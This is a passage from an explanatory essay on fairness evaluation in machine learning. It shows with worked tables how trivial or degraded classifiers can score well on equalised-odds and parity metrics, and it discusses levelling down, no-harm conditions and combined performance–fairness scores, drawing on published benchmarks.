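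The table shows what happens when half of the decisions are replaced.

| | Ordinary model | Half replaced by "no" | Half replaced by a coin | Half replaced by "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR in A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| TPR in B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| FPR in A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| FPR in B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| TPR gap | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| FPR gap | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
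| TPR ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| FPR ratio | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.735 | 0.66 | 0.585 |

Replacing half the decisions with "no" reduces the larger gap from 0.20 to 0.10. It also takes acceptances away from 260 qualified people, 200 in group A and 60 in group B. In a results table, though, it would look like a method that removes half the bias and lowers accuracy by 8.5 points.

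Unlike a difference, the TPR ratio stays at 0.75 however many decisions someone replaces with "no", because both groups' rates are multiplied by the same number. This advantage is narrow. At "always no" both rates are zero and the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined, so the evaluator needs to know what the code returns. If it returns 1, the useless classifier gets a perfect score again. Replacing decisions with "yes" or a coin flip also adds the same amount to both rates, which pushes the ratio towards 1. If the evaluator counts rejections of qualified people instead of acceptances, replacing half the decisions with "no" raises the ratio from 0.50 (0.20 against 0.40) to 0.86 (0.60 against 0.70).

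The same arithmetic shows when a fairness penalty favours a trivial classifier. Suppose the penalised loss is the error rate plus λ times the larger gap. The ordinary model has a total of 0.18 + 0.20λ, while "always no" has a total of 0.35 because it has no gap to penalise. Replacing a share s of the ordinary model's decisions with "no" gives a total on the straight line between those two, so if these mixtures were the only options, the best choice would jump from the ordinary model to "always no" as soon as λ passed 0.85. There are better options, such as the post-processing rule from the first section, which closes the gap completely with an error rate of about 0.23. But an algorithm that fails to find such a rule may end up at "always no", and the gap can't be used to detect this because it is zero in both cases.

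### How the other metrics fare

Another measure might detect what the equalised odds gap misses. The table gives the values of common measures in the running example, and its last column lists the trivial classifiers that score better than the ordinary model. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of truly negative cases that the classifier labels negative, or 1 − FPR.

| Metric (best value) | Ordinary model | Always no | Always yes | Fair coin | Trivial classifiers that beat the model |
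|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger gap (0) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All three |
| Mean absolute gap (0) | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All three |
| Equal opportunity difference (0) | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All three |
| Equalised odds ratio, worst case (1) | 0.50 | Undefined | 1 | 1 | Always yes, coin |
| Demographic parity difference (0) | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All three |
| Bias amplification (lower is better) | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 | All three |
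| Score divergence, qualified people (0) | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All three, if their scores are uninformative too |
| Accuracy gap (0) | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | Coin |
| Worst-group accuracy (1) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | None |
| Lowest TPR or TNR in any group (1) | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | None |

Demographic parity does worse on this test than equalised odds. A perfect classifier ties with the coin on equalised odds, but its demographic parity difference is 0.30, so it scores worse than the coin on that metric.

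Bias amplification has the same problem if lower values count as better. In the simple version (selection gap minus base-rate gap), a perfect classifier scores 0 and every trivial classifier scores −0.30. Replacing half the ordinary model's decisions moves its score from 0 to −0.15. Ramaswamy and colleagues, who mark lower values as better in their tables, compared three ways of debiasing classifiers of face photographs. Weighted training, which gives each protected group equal weight, had the smallest equal opportunity gap (5.7 percentage points, against 16.7 and 23.9 for the other two), a bias amplification of −2.8 and the lowest precision. They concluded that the bias now ran in the opposite direction. In the simple version, however, a negative value means only that the selection gap is smaller than the base-rate gap, which can also happen when a model becomes less informative. To tell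 the two explanations apart, we need to know which group the model selects more often.

Score divergence depends on how the classifier came to be useless. A model that gives everyone the same score, or random scores, has identical score distributions in both groups, so its divergence is zero. Raising the ordinary model's cut-off until nobody passes also makes it useless, but the scores don't change and the divergence is still 0.36. Partial damage to the scores shrinks the divergence faster than it shrinks the TPR gap. If we move a random half of the qualified people to the lowest score band, the TPR gap halves, while the divergence falls by about 65%, to 0.13.

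The accuracy gap, the difference between the groups' accuracies, is more useful here because it usually moves in the opposite direction to the equalised odds gap. The accuracy of "always no" in each group is the share of members who are unqualified, which is 0.50 in A and 0.80 in B. In general, a trivial classifier's accuracy gap is |2q − 1| times the difference in base rates, so it is zero only for a fair coin or when the base rates match. Replacing half the ordinary model's decisions with "no" halves the equalised odds gap but widens the accuracy gap from 0.04 to 0.17. An evaluator who sees the two move in opposite directions should look at the underlying rates.

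Worst-group accuracy, a classifier's lowest accuracy across the groups, ranks all the trivial classifiers below the ordinary model in this example. But like ordinary accuracy, it can rank a trivial classifier higher when few people are qualified. If only 5% of each group were qualified and the model kept its error rates, its worst-group accuracy would still be 0.80, while "always no" would score 0.95.

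The last row of the table gives a safer metric, the lowest TPR or TNR in any group. Han and colleagues suggest reporting the lowest score, and this metric applies their suggestion to both classes. A trivial classifier's TPR is q and its TNR is 1 − q, so the lower of the two cannot exceed 0.50, whatever the base rates. The metric can't replace the gap, though, because a model whose lowest rate is a TPR of 0.60 in one group could have any TPR from 0.60 to 1 in the other.

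### Two cases from a published benchmark

Real models also get high fairness scores this way. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) presents NH-Fair, a benchmark that scores image classifiers on both performance and fairness. Its equalised odds score is 100 minus the mean absolute gap in percentage points, so higher is better. A model that gives everyone the same answer would score 100. The demographic parity score is calculated the same way from the gap in selection rates.

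The table shows three of its results. Two are on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task is to say whether a person has wavy hair and the groups are women and men. One of these is for a tuned baseline, and the other is for LLaVA-1.6 34B, a general-purpose model that answers questions about images and was not trained on this task. The third result is for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on Facet, where the task is to say whether a person's face is visible.

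| | Tuned baseline, CelebA | LLaVA-1.6 34B, CelebA | CLIP, Facet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.57 | 44.83 | 33.10 |
| Equalised odds score | 81.91 | 97.41 | 98.72 |
| Demographic parity score | 67.20 | 91.92 | 98.92 |
| Accuracy gap (points) | 6.76 | 20.75 | 7.13 |
| Worst-group accuracy (%) | 83.76 | 32.69 | 31.43 |

LLaVA is much fairer than the tuned baseline on CelebA by the equalised odds score, with a mean gap of 2.6 points against 18.1. But it misclassifies more than half of the photographs, which is worse than random guessing. Answering "no" every time would be right for about 68% of them, since Ramaswamy and colleagues report that 31.9% of CelebA's training images carry the wavy-hair label.

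LLaVA can't be giving the same answer every time, because its score would then be 100. Tan and colleagues publish standard deviations in their appendix but no confusion tables, so we have to estimate its error rates from the other figures. LLaVA's accuracy was 32.7% in one group and 53.4% in the other, and its overall accuracy fits only if the higher figure belongs to women, who make up about 58% of the images. About 44% of the women and 15% of the men have the wavy-hair label. If we assume that both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, which the score suggests is nearly true, those accuracies imply a TPR of about 0.92 and an FPR of about 0.77. On that estimate, LLaVA answered "yes" for roughly four photographs in five, much like the ordinary model in the example after most of its decisions had been replaced with "yes".

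Some of LLaVA's "errors" may be reasonable judgements about hair. When Ramaswamy and colleagues looked through CelebA's photographs, they often disagreed with the wavy-hair labels and classed the attribute as inconsistently labelled. A model trained on those labels can learn the annotators' habits, while LLaVA could rely only on the ordinary meaning of "wavy hair". But this doesn't make the fairness score more meaningful, because the score counts errors against the same labels.

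CLIP's result on Facet looks even closer to a constant answer. Faces are visible in about 33% of the images, so "always yes" would have an accuracy of about 33%, and CLIP's is 33.10%. Each group's accuracy would then be the share of its members whose faces are visible, and the accuracy gap of 7 points would reflect a difference between the photographs, not between the model's error rates. However, accuracy alone doesn't settle this, because a model with a TPR of 0.50 and an FPR of 0.75 would also have an accuracy of about 33% while often giving both answers. CLIP's score of 98.72 out of 100 means that it gave at least some of each. It is safe to conclude that its decisions were of little use despite this high score.

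In both cases the problem shows up in the accuracy gap and worst-group accuracy but not in the two parity scores. Tan and colleagues note that a classifier that always gives the same answer satisfies demographic parity, and their procedure for choosing each debiasing method's settings includes a safeguard against random guessing. That safeguard doesn't apply to LLaVA and CLIP, which they tested unmodified. They also report that larger question-answering models tend to score better on the parity metrics, and suggest that these models have become more confident and consistent across groups. But LLaVA's consistency across groups on CelebA seems to have come largely from answering "yes" for nearly everyone.

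### Is it enough to report accuracy as well?

One objection is that researchers rarely publish a gap by itself. Most results tables also report accuracy, and a reader who sees an accuracy of 44.83 beside one of 86.57 will soon notice how much worse the first classifier is.

This works for CelebA because LLaVA tended to predict the rarer class. A trivial classifier that always predicts the more common class is much harder to spot, because its accuracy equals that class's share of the data. To see how much this matters, suppose both groups in the running example had the same share of qualified people and the ordinary model kept its TPRs and FPRs.

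| Share qualified | Accuracy of the ordinary model | Accuracy of "always no" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.84 | 0.95 |

With balanced classes, "always no" is easy to spot from its low accuracy. When only 20% of cases are positive, the ordinary model is just two points more accurate. Below about 18%, "always no" is more accurate and also has the smaller gap, so a reader with both columns would conclude that it is the better classifier. The comparison is a little unfair to the ordinary model, because a developer who wanted high accuracy on such data would train it to reject more people. But its accuracy would then be roughly the same as that of "always no", and a reader could tell almost nothing from the accuracy column about which of the two was useful. This situation is common, because fraud, serious illness and loan default are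 all rare enough to produce it.

A stricter version of the reply is to compare gaps only among models that are about equally accurate. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) studies sets of models whose accuracy is within a fixed tolerance of the best possible classifier's. A tolerance limits the problem when the model is much better than a constant answer. In the original example, replacing every decision with "no" lowers accuracy by 17 points, so someone can replace at most 12% of them within a two-point tolerance, and the gap falls only from 0.20 to 0.18. If 20% of people are qualified, though, "always no" is within the same tolerance and has a gap of zero.

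Dai and colleagues also found that careful changes can reduce a gap far more than random ones for the same loss of accuracy. On datasets about German credit and health insurance, they could remove the entire gap in selection rates by changing the best classifier's least certain decisions, which lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In the running example, random replacements that lowered accuracy by half a point would reduce the TPR gap by only 0.006. So when a method greatly reduces the gap with almost no loss of accuracy, random damage probably doesn't explain the result, provided that a constant answer would have been clearly less accurate than the original model.

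Where classes are unbalanced, researchers often replace accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Tan and colleagues do this for their skin-disease datasets. Scores that carry no information have an AUC of 0.5 however rare the disease is. But the AUC is calculated from the scores, while equalised odds depends on the decisions. If a developer keeps a good model's scores but raises the cut-off until the model classifies everyone as negative, the AUC stays as high as before and the equalised-odds gap drops to zero. A results table with those two metrics would make this useless classifier look excellent and perfectly fair.

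Ramaswamy and colleagues partly address this in their experiments. They set the cut-off so that the number of positive predictions matches the number of positive labels in a validation set, which rules out both constant classifiers but not random selection. In the running example, accepting a random 35% of applicants gives an accuracy of 0.545 and no gap, apart from chance. They therefore also report average precision, which summarises how well a model's scores rank positive cases above negative ones, to check that the model has learned a reasonable rule. Random scores give an average precision about equal to the share of positive cases, so readers need to know that share to judge whether a value is good.

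A simpler check on the decisions themselves is to subtract the FPR from the TPR within each group. The result is 1 for a perfect classifier, 0 for every trivial one and negative for one that would do better with its answers reversed. These values don't depend on how common the positive class is. The ordinary model scores 0.60 in group A and 0.50 in group B. Replacing half its decisions with those of any trivial classifier lowers the scores to 0.30 and 0.25. For LLaVA on CelebA, the estimated rates give about 0.15.

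## Checking whether a smaller gap made any group worse off

In the running example, the ordinary model accepts 80% of qualified people in group A and 60% in group B. The organisation could close this gap by randomly rejecting a quarter of the people it now accepts from A. Group A's TPR would fall to 0.60 and another 100 qualified people would be rejected, while nothing would change for group B. Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for closing a gap by making a better-served group worse off without benefiting the other. Group A's FPR would also fall, to 0.15, so the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps would shrink from 0.20 to 0.05. Overall accuracy would drop only from 0.82 to 0.78, so the result wouldn't look like a trivial classifier.

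Levelling down is usually less obvious than this. The post-processing rule for equalised odds from the first section changes decisions in both groups. In A, it rejects about 88 qualified people whom the ordinary model accepted. In B, it accepts five more qualified people and 45 more unqualified ones. But the organisation could make those changes in B without changing any decisions in A, as in the last column below.

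| | Ordinary model | A's acceptances cut by a quarter | Full equalised odds rule | Rule applied to B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR in A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.80 |
| TPR in B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| FPR in A | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.156 | 0.20 |
| FPR in B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| Larger gap | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.175 |
| Accuracy in A | 0.80 | 0.725 | 0.734 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy in B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
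| People accepted | 700 | 575 | 641 | 750 |

Group B has the same error rates in the last two columns, and group A gets more accurate predictions in the last one. Ranking the options by gap would still place the last column far behind the full rule.

### Why parity metrics allow it

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that this happens by default. Equal opportunity requires the groups' TPRs to match but doesn't specify the level, so developers choose the most accurate classifier among those that match. Reversing a classifier's least certain decisions reduces accuracy only slightly, as Dai and colleagues also found. The most accurate way to reach parity is therefore to reverse such decisions in both groups, from negative to positive in the worse-served group and from positive to negative in the better-served one. Raising only the worse-served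 group's TPR would mean reversing decisions that the classifier was more confident about, which reduces accuracy more. Nobody has to decide that equality is worth making the better-served group worse off, and Mittelstadt and colleagues call the result "strict egalitarianism by default".

Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and has a lower TPR for Black patients than for white patients. Its developers first move the least certain Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. Eventually any further change of this kind would reduce accuracy too much, and a gap remains. The only way left to close it is to move some white patients to "low risk", which makes the system miss more of their cancers. With the running example's figures and 500 future cancer patients in group A, the full equalised odds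 rule would miss 88 more of them.

Mittelstadt and colleagues object to a loss for the better-served group when the other group's gain doesn't depend on it. They tested this on the Adult census data, in which fewer than a quarter of people have a high income. Enforcing demographic parity raised women's selection rate and lowered men's. They then raised women's rate to the same level without changing any decisions about men, which showed that the women's gain didn't require the men's loss. Overall accuracy was also higher than under parity.

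They propose a minimum rate constraint instead, which requires every group to have at least a certain TPR, selection rate or other rate. Lowering a group's rate never helps meet a minimum. On the Adult data, as they raised the minimum selection rate, women's rate rose until it reached men's, and then both rose together. Accuracy was lower than with an ordinary parity constraint at the same gap.

Equalised odds makes levelling up harder, because it covers both kinds of error. If the organisation raises B's TPR by accepting more people from B, B's FPR rises too. To reach a TPR of 0.80 by randomly accepting people the model had rejected, it would have to accept half of them, and B's FPR would rise from 0.10 to 0.55. Using the model's scores to choose whom to accept would raise the FPR less, but only a better model can improve both rates at once. *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled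 cancer screening* therefore recommends adjusting a group's results only when there is evidence that the system underdiagnoses the group, and when follow-up carries little risk compared with the benefit of finding a cancer. Ideally, a person also reviews each referral, such as the specialist nurse who assesses whether a patient is fit for a colonoscopy.

### When a loss may be justified

Strict egalitarians hold that equality is good in itself, so a levelled-down outcome is better in at least one respect even if it benefits nobody. Critics usually reply that, on this view, abolishing public housing because some people can't get it would be an improvement. Most egalitarians avoid this problem by valuing welfare as well as equality. They can still say that abolishing public housing removes an inequality without having to prefer it overall.

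Other defences of levelling down depend on what equality achieves. In US college sport, men's teams have historically received much more money than women's, and most colleges couldn't afford to fund everyone at the men's level, so some levelling down is the only way to share the budget fairly. Levelling down can also be a form of protest. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts settled whether same-sex couples could marry. But it can also be used to resist equality, as when Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools to avoid desegregating them.

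Mittelstadt and colleagues think these defences rarely fit machine learning, because developers seldom state what the loss is meant to achieve. But the argument from a shared resource fits many real decisions. If the organisation in the example had exactly 700 places, every extra acceptance in B would require one fewer in A. Cancer diagnosis is different, because missing one patient's tumour doesn't help to find another's unless scans are scarce.

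When the resource is limited, an evaluator can check whether the places taken from one group went to the other. Cutting A's acceptances by a quarter leaves 125 of the 700 places empty, and the full equalised odds rule leaves 59 empty. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) describes a similar problem in a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement. The system reduced demographic differences in who saw certain ads, as the settlement's metrics required, but it also made those ads more expensive, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The audit recommends that future regulation explicitly address levelling down.

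### Comparing each group with the ordinary model

The basic test is to compare each group's TPR and FPR before and after debiasing. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) advises researchers to report average performance and the performance of every subgroup, not only a gap or the worst group's accuracy. Worst-group performance is a useful warning sign but can miss levelling down completely. For example, when the organisation cuts A's acceptances by a quarter, the lowest TPR in any group stays at 0.60.

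A stricter test is the no-harm condition, which Tan and colleagues use in NH-Fair. A group's risk is its average loss, such as its error rate. The condition requires that

risk of group a under the debiased model ≤ risk of group a under the ordinary model, for every group a.

Whether a method appears to harm a group depends on which risk is used. With the error rate as the risk, the full equalised odds rule harms both groups, because accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.734 in A and from 0.84 to 0.80 in B. Yet qualified people in B are slightly better off. A method can also pass on the error rate while harming qualified people. Suppose it lowers B's TPR from 0.60 to 0.50 and its FPR from 0.10 to 0.05. B's accuracy rises to 0.86, so the method passes, although it rejects 20 more qualified people from B and widens the TPR gap to 0.30. For equalised odds, it's safer to apply the condition to the TPR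 and the FPR separately.

The condition also depends on the comparison model. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, measure how much of the possible improvement each group receives:

relative improvement = (baseline risk − model's risk) / (baseline risk − lowest possible risk for that group).

The new criterion selects the model whose lowest relative improvement across groups is highest. In one example, models predict the incomes of workers in North Dakota from their ages, and improvement is measured against a baseline. An existing method, minimax regret, minimises the largest shortfall from any group's best possible result. It gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement and white workers −74%, so predictions for white workers were worse than the baseline. The new criterion gave both groups 57%. But the baseline is a trivial predictor, such as the average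 income or the most common class. In the running example it would be "always no", which has an error rate of 0.50 in group A. The classifier that cuts A's acceptances by a quarter would count as harmless, because its error rate there is only 0.275.

### Can any method pass?

Ordinary training minimises average loss over everyone in the training data. If it finds the minimum, no model of the same type can lower one group's training loss without raising another's, because a model that did so would have a lower average loss. Economists call this Pareto efficiency. So a debiasing method that changes the groups' training losses must raise at least one of them, unless it uses a more flexible type of model.

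Fairness penalties often produce inefficient models, meaning that another model could serve one group better without serving the other worse. In *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) trained logistic regression models on three samples of US employment data, with men and women as the groups. The models moved away from the efficient set as the fairness penalty increased. The penalty targeted individual fairness, so the size of the effect may differ for equalised odds. The paper's own method, BADR, gives each group's loss a weight and searches for the weights that minimise a chosen fairness metric. This avoids inefficient models, but it can still leave a group worse off than under the ordinary model.

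Several recent definitions directly exclude levelling down. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a floor for each group, based on what the group would receive without any fairness requirement. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) imposes the no-harm condition alongside a fairness constraint, and trains a separate classifier for each group on shared features. The separate classifiers provide more flexibility than a single model.

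*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) also trains separate classifiers, but its method learns how to divide people into groups. The first requirement, rationality, is that each group does at least as well as under one classifier trained on everybody. The second, envy-freeness, is that no group would do better with another group's classifier. Neither requires equal error rates. A learned group may contain people from both A and B, and then the guarantee doesn't extend to A or B.

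On new data the efficiency argument no longer holds, because a model with a higher training loss may generalise better. Tan and colleagues tested how often this happens. They compared each group's accuracy (or AUC, for skin disease) with that of a tuned baseline and sorted the debiased models into four zones. For each method and dataset, they looked for a model first in the "optimal" zone, then "sub-optimal", then "degradation", and never chose one from "unwanted". They took the model with the smallest accuracy gap in either of the first two zones, but the one closest to the baseline in "degradation", to avoid picking a model that was equally bad for everyone.

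They made this choice using validation data and checked the zones on test data. The table gives test counts for all 13 methods and validation counts for eight of them.

| Zone | Better-served group | Worse-served group | Validation, 8 methods | Test, same 8 methods | Test, all 13 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Gains | Gains | 35 | 21 | 29 |
| Sub-optimal | Loses | Gains | 8 | 4 | 9 |
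| Degradation | Loses | Loses | 13 | 25 | 39 |
| Unwanted | Gains | Loses | 0 | 6 | 13 |
| Total | | | 56 | 56 | 90 |

On test data, 52 of the 90 models served the worse-off group less well than the baseline did. We'd expect the drop from validation to test when someone picks the best of many models on one sample, since some do well there by luck. The zones also have no margin for error. On CelebA, one method raised the worse-off group's accuracy from 83.76% to 83.78% and left the other group at about 90.52%, so a tiny change could move it to a different zone. Only RandAugment, which randomly distorts training images and wasn't designed for fairness, stayed in the optimal zone on all seven datasets.

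### Do debiasing methods usually level down?

Which groups debiasing makes worse off seems to depend on the type of data. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) applied eight debiasing methods to 32 tasks with tabular data, such as predicting income or credit risk, and repeated each experiment 20 times. The privileged group's TPR fell significantly in 130 of the 256 combinations of method and task and rose in 19. The unprivileged group's TPR rose in 142 and fell in 11. They call this pattern zero-sum and contrast it with earlier studies of images and text, where debiasing often made every group worse off.

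One explanation for the difference is that image models can fit their training data almost perfectly. The training gap then almost disappears, so a penalty on it has little to correct, and the real gap appears only on new data. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite Dominik Zietlow and others, who found that none of the computer vision methods they examined had measured error rates on held-out data. Most of those methods reduced the TPR gap by lowering the average TPR of every group. In Chen and colleagues' tabular tasks, the average training error was 9%, and debiasing changed the groups' rates in the same directions on training and test data.

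But "zero-sum" doesn't mean that one group's loss was necessary for the other's gain. Chen and colleagues checked this by applying MirrorFair, the strongest of the eight methods, only to the unprivileged group and keeping the original predictions for everyone else. Compared with the full method, the privileged group's TPR was significantly higher in 16 of the 32 tasks and lower in one. The unprivileged group's TPR was about the same in 31 tasks, as expected, since its treatment hadn't changed. Accuracy was similar in 28 tasks. But this version did worse on average odds difference in 12 tasks and better in only one.

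This is strong evidence that gap metrics can favour an avoidable loss. However, the one-sided version raised the overall selection rate by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the full method, and gave the privileged group more false positives. An organisation with a fixed number of places would have to offset the extra selections by rejecting other people.

*Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compares six strategies on chest X-rays covering 15 findings. Some of the strategies edit the images to hide signs of a patient's age or sex. The spread of AUC across subgroups didn't differ significantly between strategies (p = 0.32), but the AUC of the worst-served subgroup differed clearly, and it was lowest under one of the image-editing strategies. A researcher who looked only at the spread would have had no reason to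 avoid that strategy.

### When the worst-served group gains and the gap grows

Suppose a new model raises group B's TPR from 0.60 to 0.65 and group A's from 0.80 to 0.95, without changing the FPRs. Both groups benefit and the lowest TPR improves, but the TPR gap grows from 0.20 to 0.30. Worst-group performance and the no-harm condition can't detect the wider gap, because neither compares the groups with each other.

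NH-Fair contains several real examples, and the table shows three of them with Tan and colleagues' equalised odds score (higher is better). GroupDRO trains a model to minimise the loss on the worst-served group. Bias Mimicking resamples the training data, and LAFTR is designed to remove group information from a model's internal features.

| Method and data | Worst-group performance, baseline → method | Equalised odds score, baseline → method |
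|---|---|---|
| Bias Mimicking, HAM10000 (skin lesions, by age) | AUC 84.67 → 86.49 | 86.79 → 85.65 |
| GroupDRO, Fitz17k (skin disease, by skin type) | AUC 88.39 → 90.06 | 94.92 → 94.36 |
| LAFTR, Facet (visible faces, by gender) | Accuracy 64.25 → 68.60 | 96.47 → 96.38 |

The changes in the equalised odds score are small. In the two medical cases, part of the disagreement may arise because AUC ignores the decision threshold. But the Facet result shows that a parity score may barely change even when the worst-served group gains more than four points of accuracy.

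*Explainable AI for chest radiographs* describes a similar conflict between the two halves of equalised odds. Balanced sampling and adversarial debiasing reduced the excess of false positives among women in a pneumonia detector, but sensitivity (the TPR) improved more for men, so the sensitivity gap widened.

A gap can also grow because a method overshoots. *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* (Yata, Jena and colleagues, 2026) compared a debiased neural network with logistic regression. Patients over 50 had the lowest TPR of the three age groups under logistic regression, at 0.56, and the highest under the debiased network, at 0.78. TPR for patients under 30 fell from 0.625 to 0.5625, the new lowest. The lowest TPR therefore rose very slightly, while the gap more than doubled, from 0.10 to 0.22. The loss among younger patients is visible in the rates by age group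 but not in worst-group TPR. However, the test data included only nine people over 50 with diabetes and 16 under 30, so these changes amount to two more older patients and one fewer younger patient diagnosed correctly.

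## Scores that combine performance and fairness

An evaluator who checks the gap, the accuracy and each group's error rates often finds that one method is better on some measures and worse on others. In the running example, the full equalised odds rule has no gap and an accuracy of 0.767, while cutting group A's acceptances by a quarter leaves a gap of 0.05 and an accuracy of 0.783. Someone has to decide whether the extra fairness is worth the lost accuracy. Several researchers have proposed scores that combine the two in one number. Each score fixes how much accuracy a given gain in fairness is worth, whether or not its users know the amount.

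### The performance–fairness curve

Running a debiasing method at many settings, such as different values of the penalty weight λ, produces many models. We can plot each model with performance on one axis and fairness on the other. Fairness here means 1 minus the gap, so higher is better on both axes.

Some models drop out immediately because another model dominates them. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, define dominance using accuracy and the demographic parity gap, and the same definition works for equalised odds. Model f dominates model g if

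accuracy(f) ≥ accuracy(g) and gap(f) ≤ gap(g), with at least one of the two strict.

The full equalised odds rule dominates "always no", since neither has a gap and the rule is more accurate (0.767 against 0.65). It doesn't dominate the ordinary model, which is more accurate than the rule. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto front. The front of a single method is its performance–fairness curve, which shows the best fairness the method reaches at each level of performance.

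If one method's curve lies above another's everywhere, that method is better at every trade-off between accuracy and fairness. But curves often cross, and then neither method is better overall. Suppose method X leaves a gap of 0.10 at an accuracy of 0.81 and a gap of 0.06 at 0.76, while method Y leaves gaps of 0.14 and 0.02 at the same accuracies. An organisation that needs an accuracy of 0.81 should choose X, and one that can accept 0.76 should choose Y.

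Even dominance can mislead, because it depends on the metrics on the axes. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example with two people in one group and four in another. Before debiasing, the model accepts nobody from the first group and three people from the second. Afterwards, it still accepts nobody from the first group and accepts only one person from the second. Accuracy is four out of six both times and the demographic parity gap falls from 0.75 to 0.25, so the second model dominates the first. The larger equalised odds gap also falls, from 1 to 0.5. But nobody in the first group gains anything, and a qualified person in the second loses their place. Applying the no-harm condition to TPRs would reveal this loss, which a plot of accuracy against either gap can't show.

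### Distance to the optimum

The simplest combined score measures how far a model lies from a perfect one. Han and colleagues, whose checklist for fairness scores appeared earlier, call it the distance to the optimum (DTO):

DTO = √((1 − performance)² + (1 − fairness)²).

For the ordinary model this is √(0.18² + 0.20²) = 0.269. The full equalised odds rule scores 0.233, and cutting A's acceptances by a quarter scores 0.223. Lower is better, so the model that levels down scores best of the three. A dominating model always has a smaller distance than the model it dominates, so the model with the smallest distance is on the Pareto front. The geometry determines which point on the front has the smallest distance.

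The order also depends on where the ideal point is. Debiased models seldom perform better than the ordinary model, so Han and colleagues also consider an ideal point with perfect fairness and the ordinary model's performance. In the example, that point has an accuracy of 0.82, which puts the full rule 0.053 away and the quarter cut 0.063 away, reversing their order. Han and colleagues show that moving the ideal point from the best achieved performance up to 1, as they do in their results, favours models with higher performance.

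### Four methods, seven selection rules

The distance is a score for one model, but a debiasing method produces a curve of models, so researchers have to choose one from each curve before comparing distances. Han and colleagues used BIOS, the biographies dataset from the earlier sections, to test how much this choice matters. They measured performance by accuracy and fairness by TPR gaps. The ordinary model had an accuracy of about 82% and a fairness score of about 58%.

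Han and colleagues compared four methods. INLP repeatedly removes information that reveals the person's group from the numerical representation of a text, and each further round reduces accuracy somewhat. ADV trains the classifier against an adversary, a second model trained to predict the group from the classifier's internal features. DADV and A-ADV are later variants of ADV. For each method, Han and colleagues used seven rules to select models on development data, then measured the selected models' distance from perfect performance and fairness on test data. The table gives these distances in percentage points, with the best in bold.

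| Selection rule | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |
| Highest performance | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest performance with fairness at least 5 points above the ordinary model | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | **39.5** |
| The same, at least 10 points above | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | **39.0** |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
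| Highest fairness with performance at most 5 points below the ordinary model | 41.9 | 41.2 | **40.4** | 43.8 |
| The same, at most 10 points below | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |

Every method ranks first under at least one rule, and A-ADV ranks first under three and last under three. Researchers have used most of these types of rule in published work, and have also chosen models by looking at the plot. A paper's choice of rule can therefore determine its conclusion.

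Some of the wins are narrow, such as ADV's 0.7-point win under the last rule. The models chosen by smallest distance also vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 5 points in accuracy for each adversarial method and up to 8 in fairness. But the difference under the rule for highest fairness isn't noise. INLP's selected model had a fairness of 100 and an accuracy of 29.8%. Professors make up 29.9% of the training biographies, so this model almost certainly labelled nearly everybody a professor. Its distance of 70.2 is clearly bad, because in this dataset even the most common profession covers less than a third of people.

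### The area under the curve

Han and colleagues propose skipping the selection step and scoring the whole curve. They measure the distance from the ideal point to the curve in every direction and combine these distances into the area between the point and the curve. The smaller this area, the larger the area under the curve, which they report as AUC-PFC. This metric is unrelated to the AUC that measures how well scores rank people. Moving the ideal point doesn't affect the comparison, because it adds the same area for every method.

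INLP scores 39.8, ADV 43.6, DADV 44.5 and A-ADV 44.0, on a scale where 100 would be perfect. Han and colleagues conclude that DADV is slightly better than A-ADV overall. The difference of half a point of area is small, because spread over half the accuracy scale it amounts to an average fairness difference of one percentage point.

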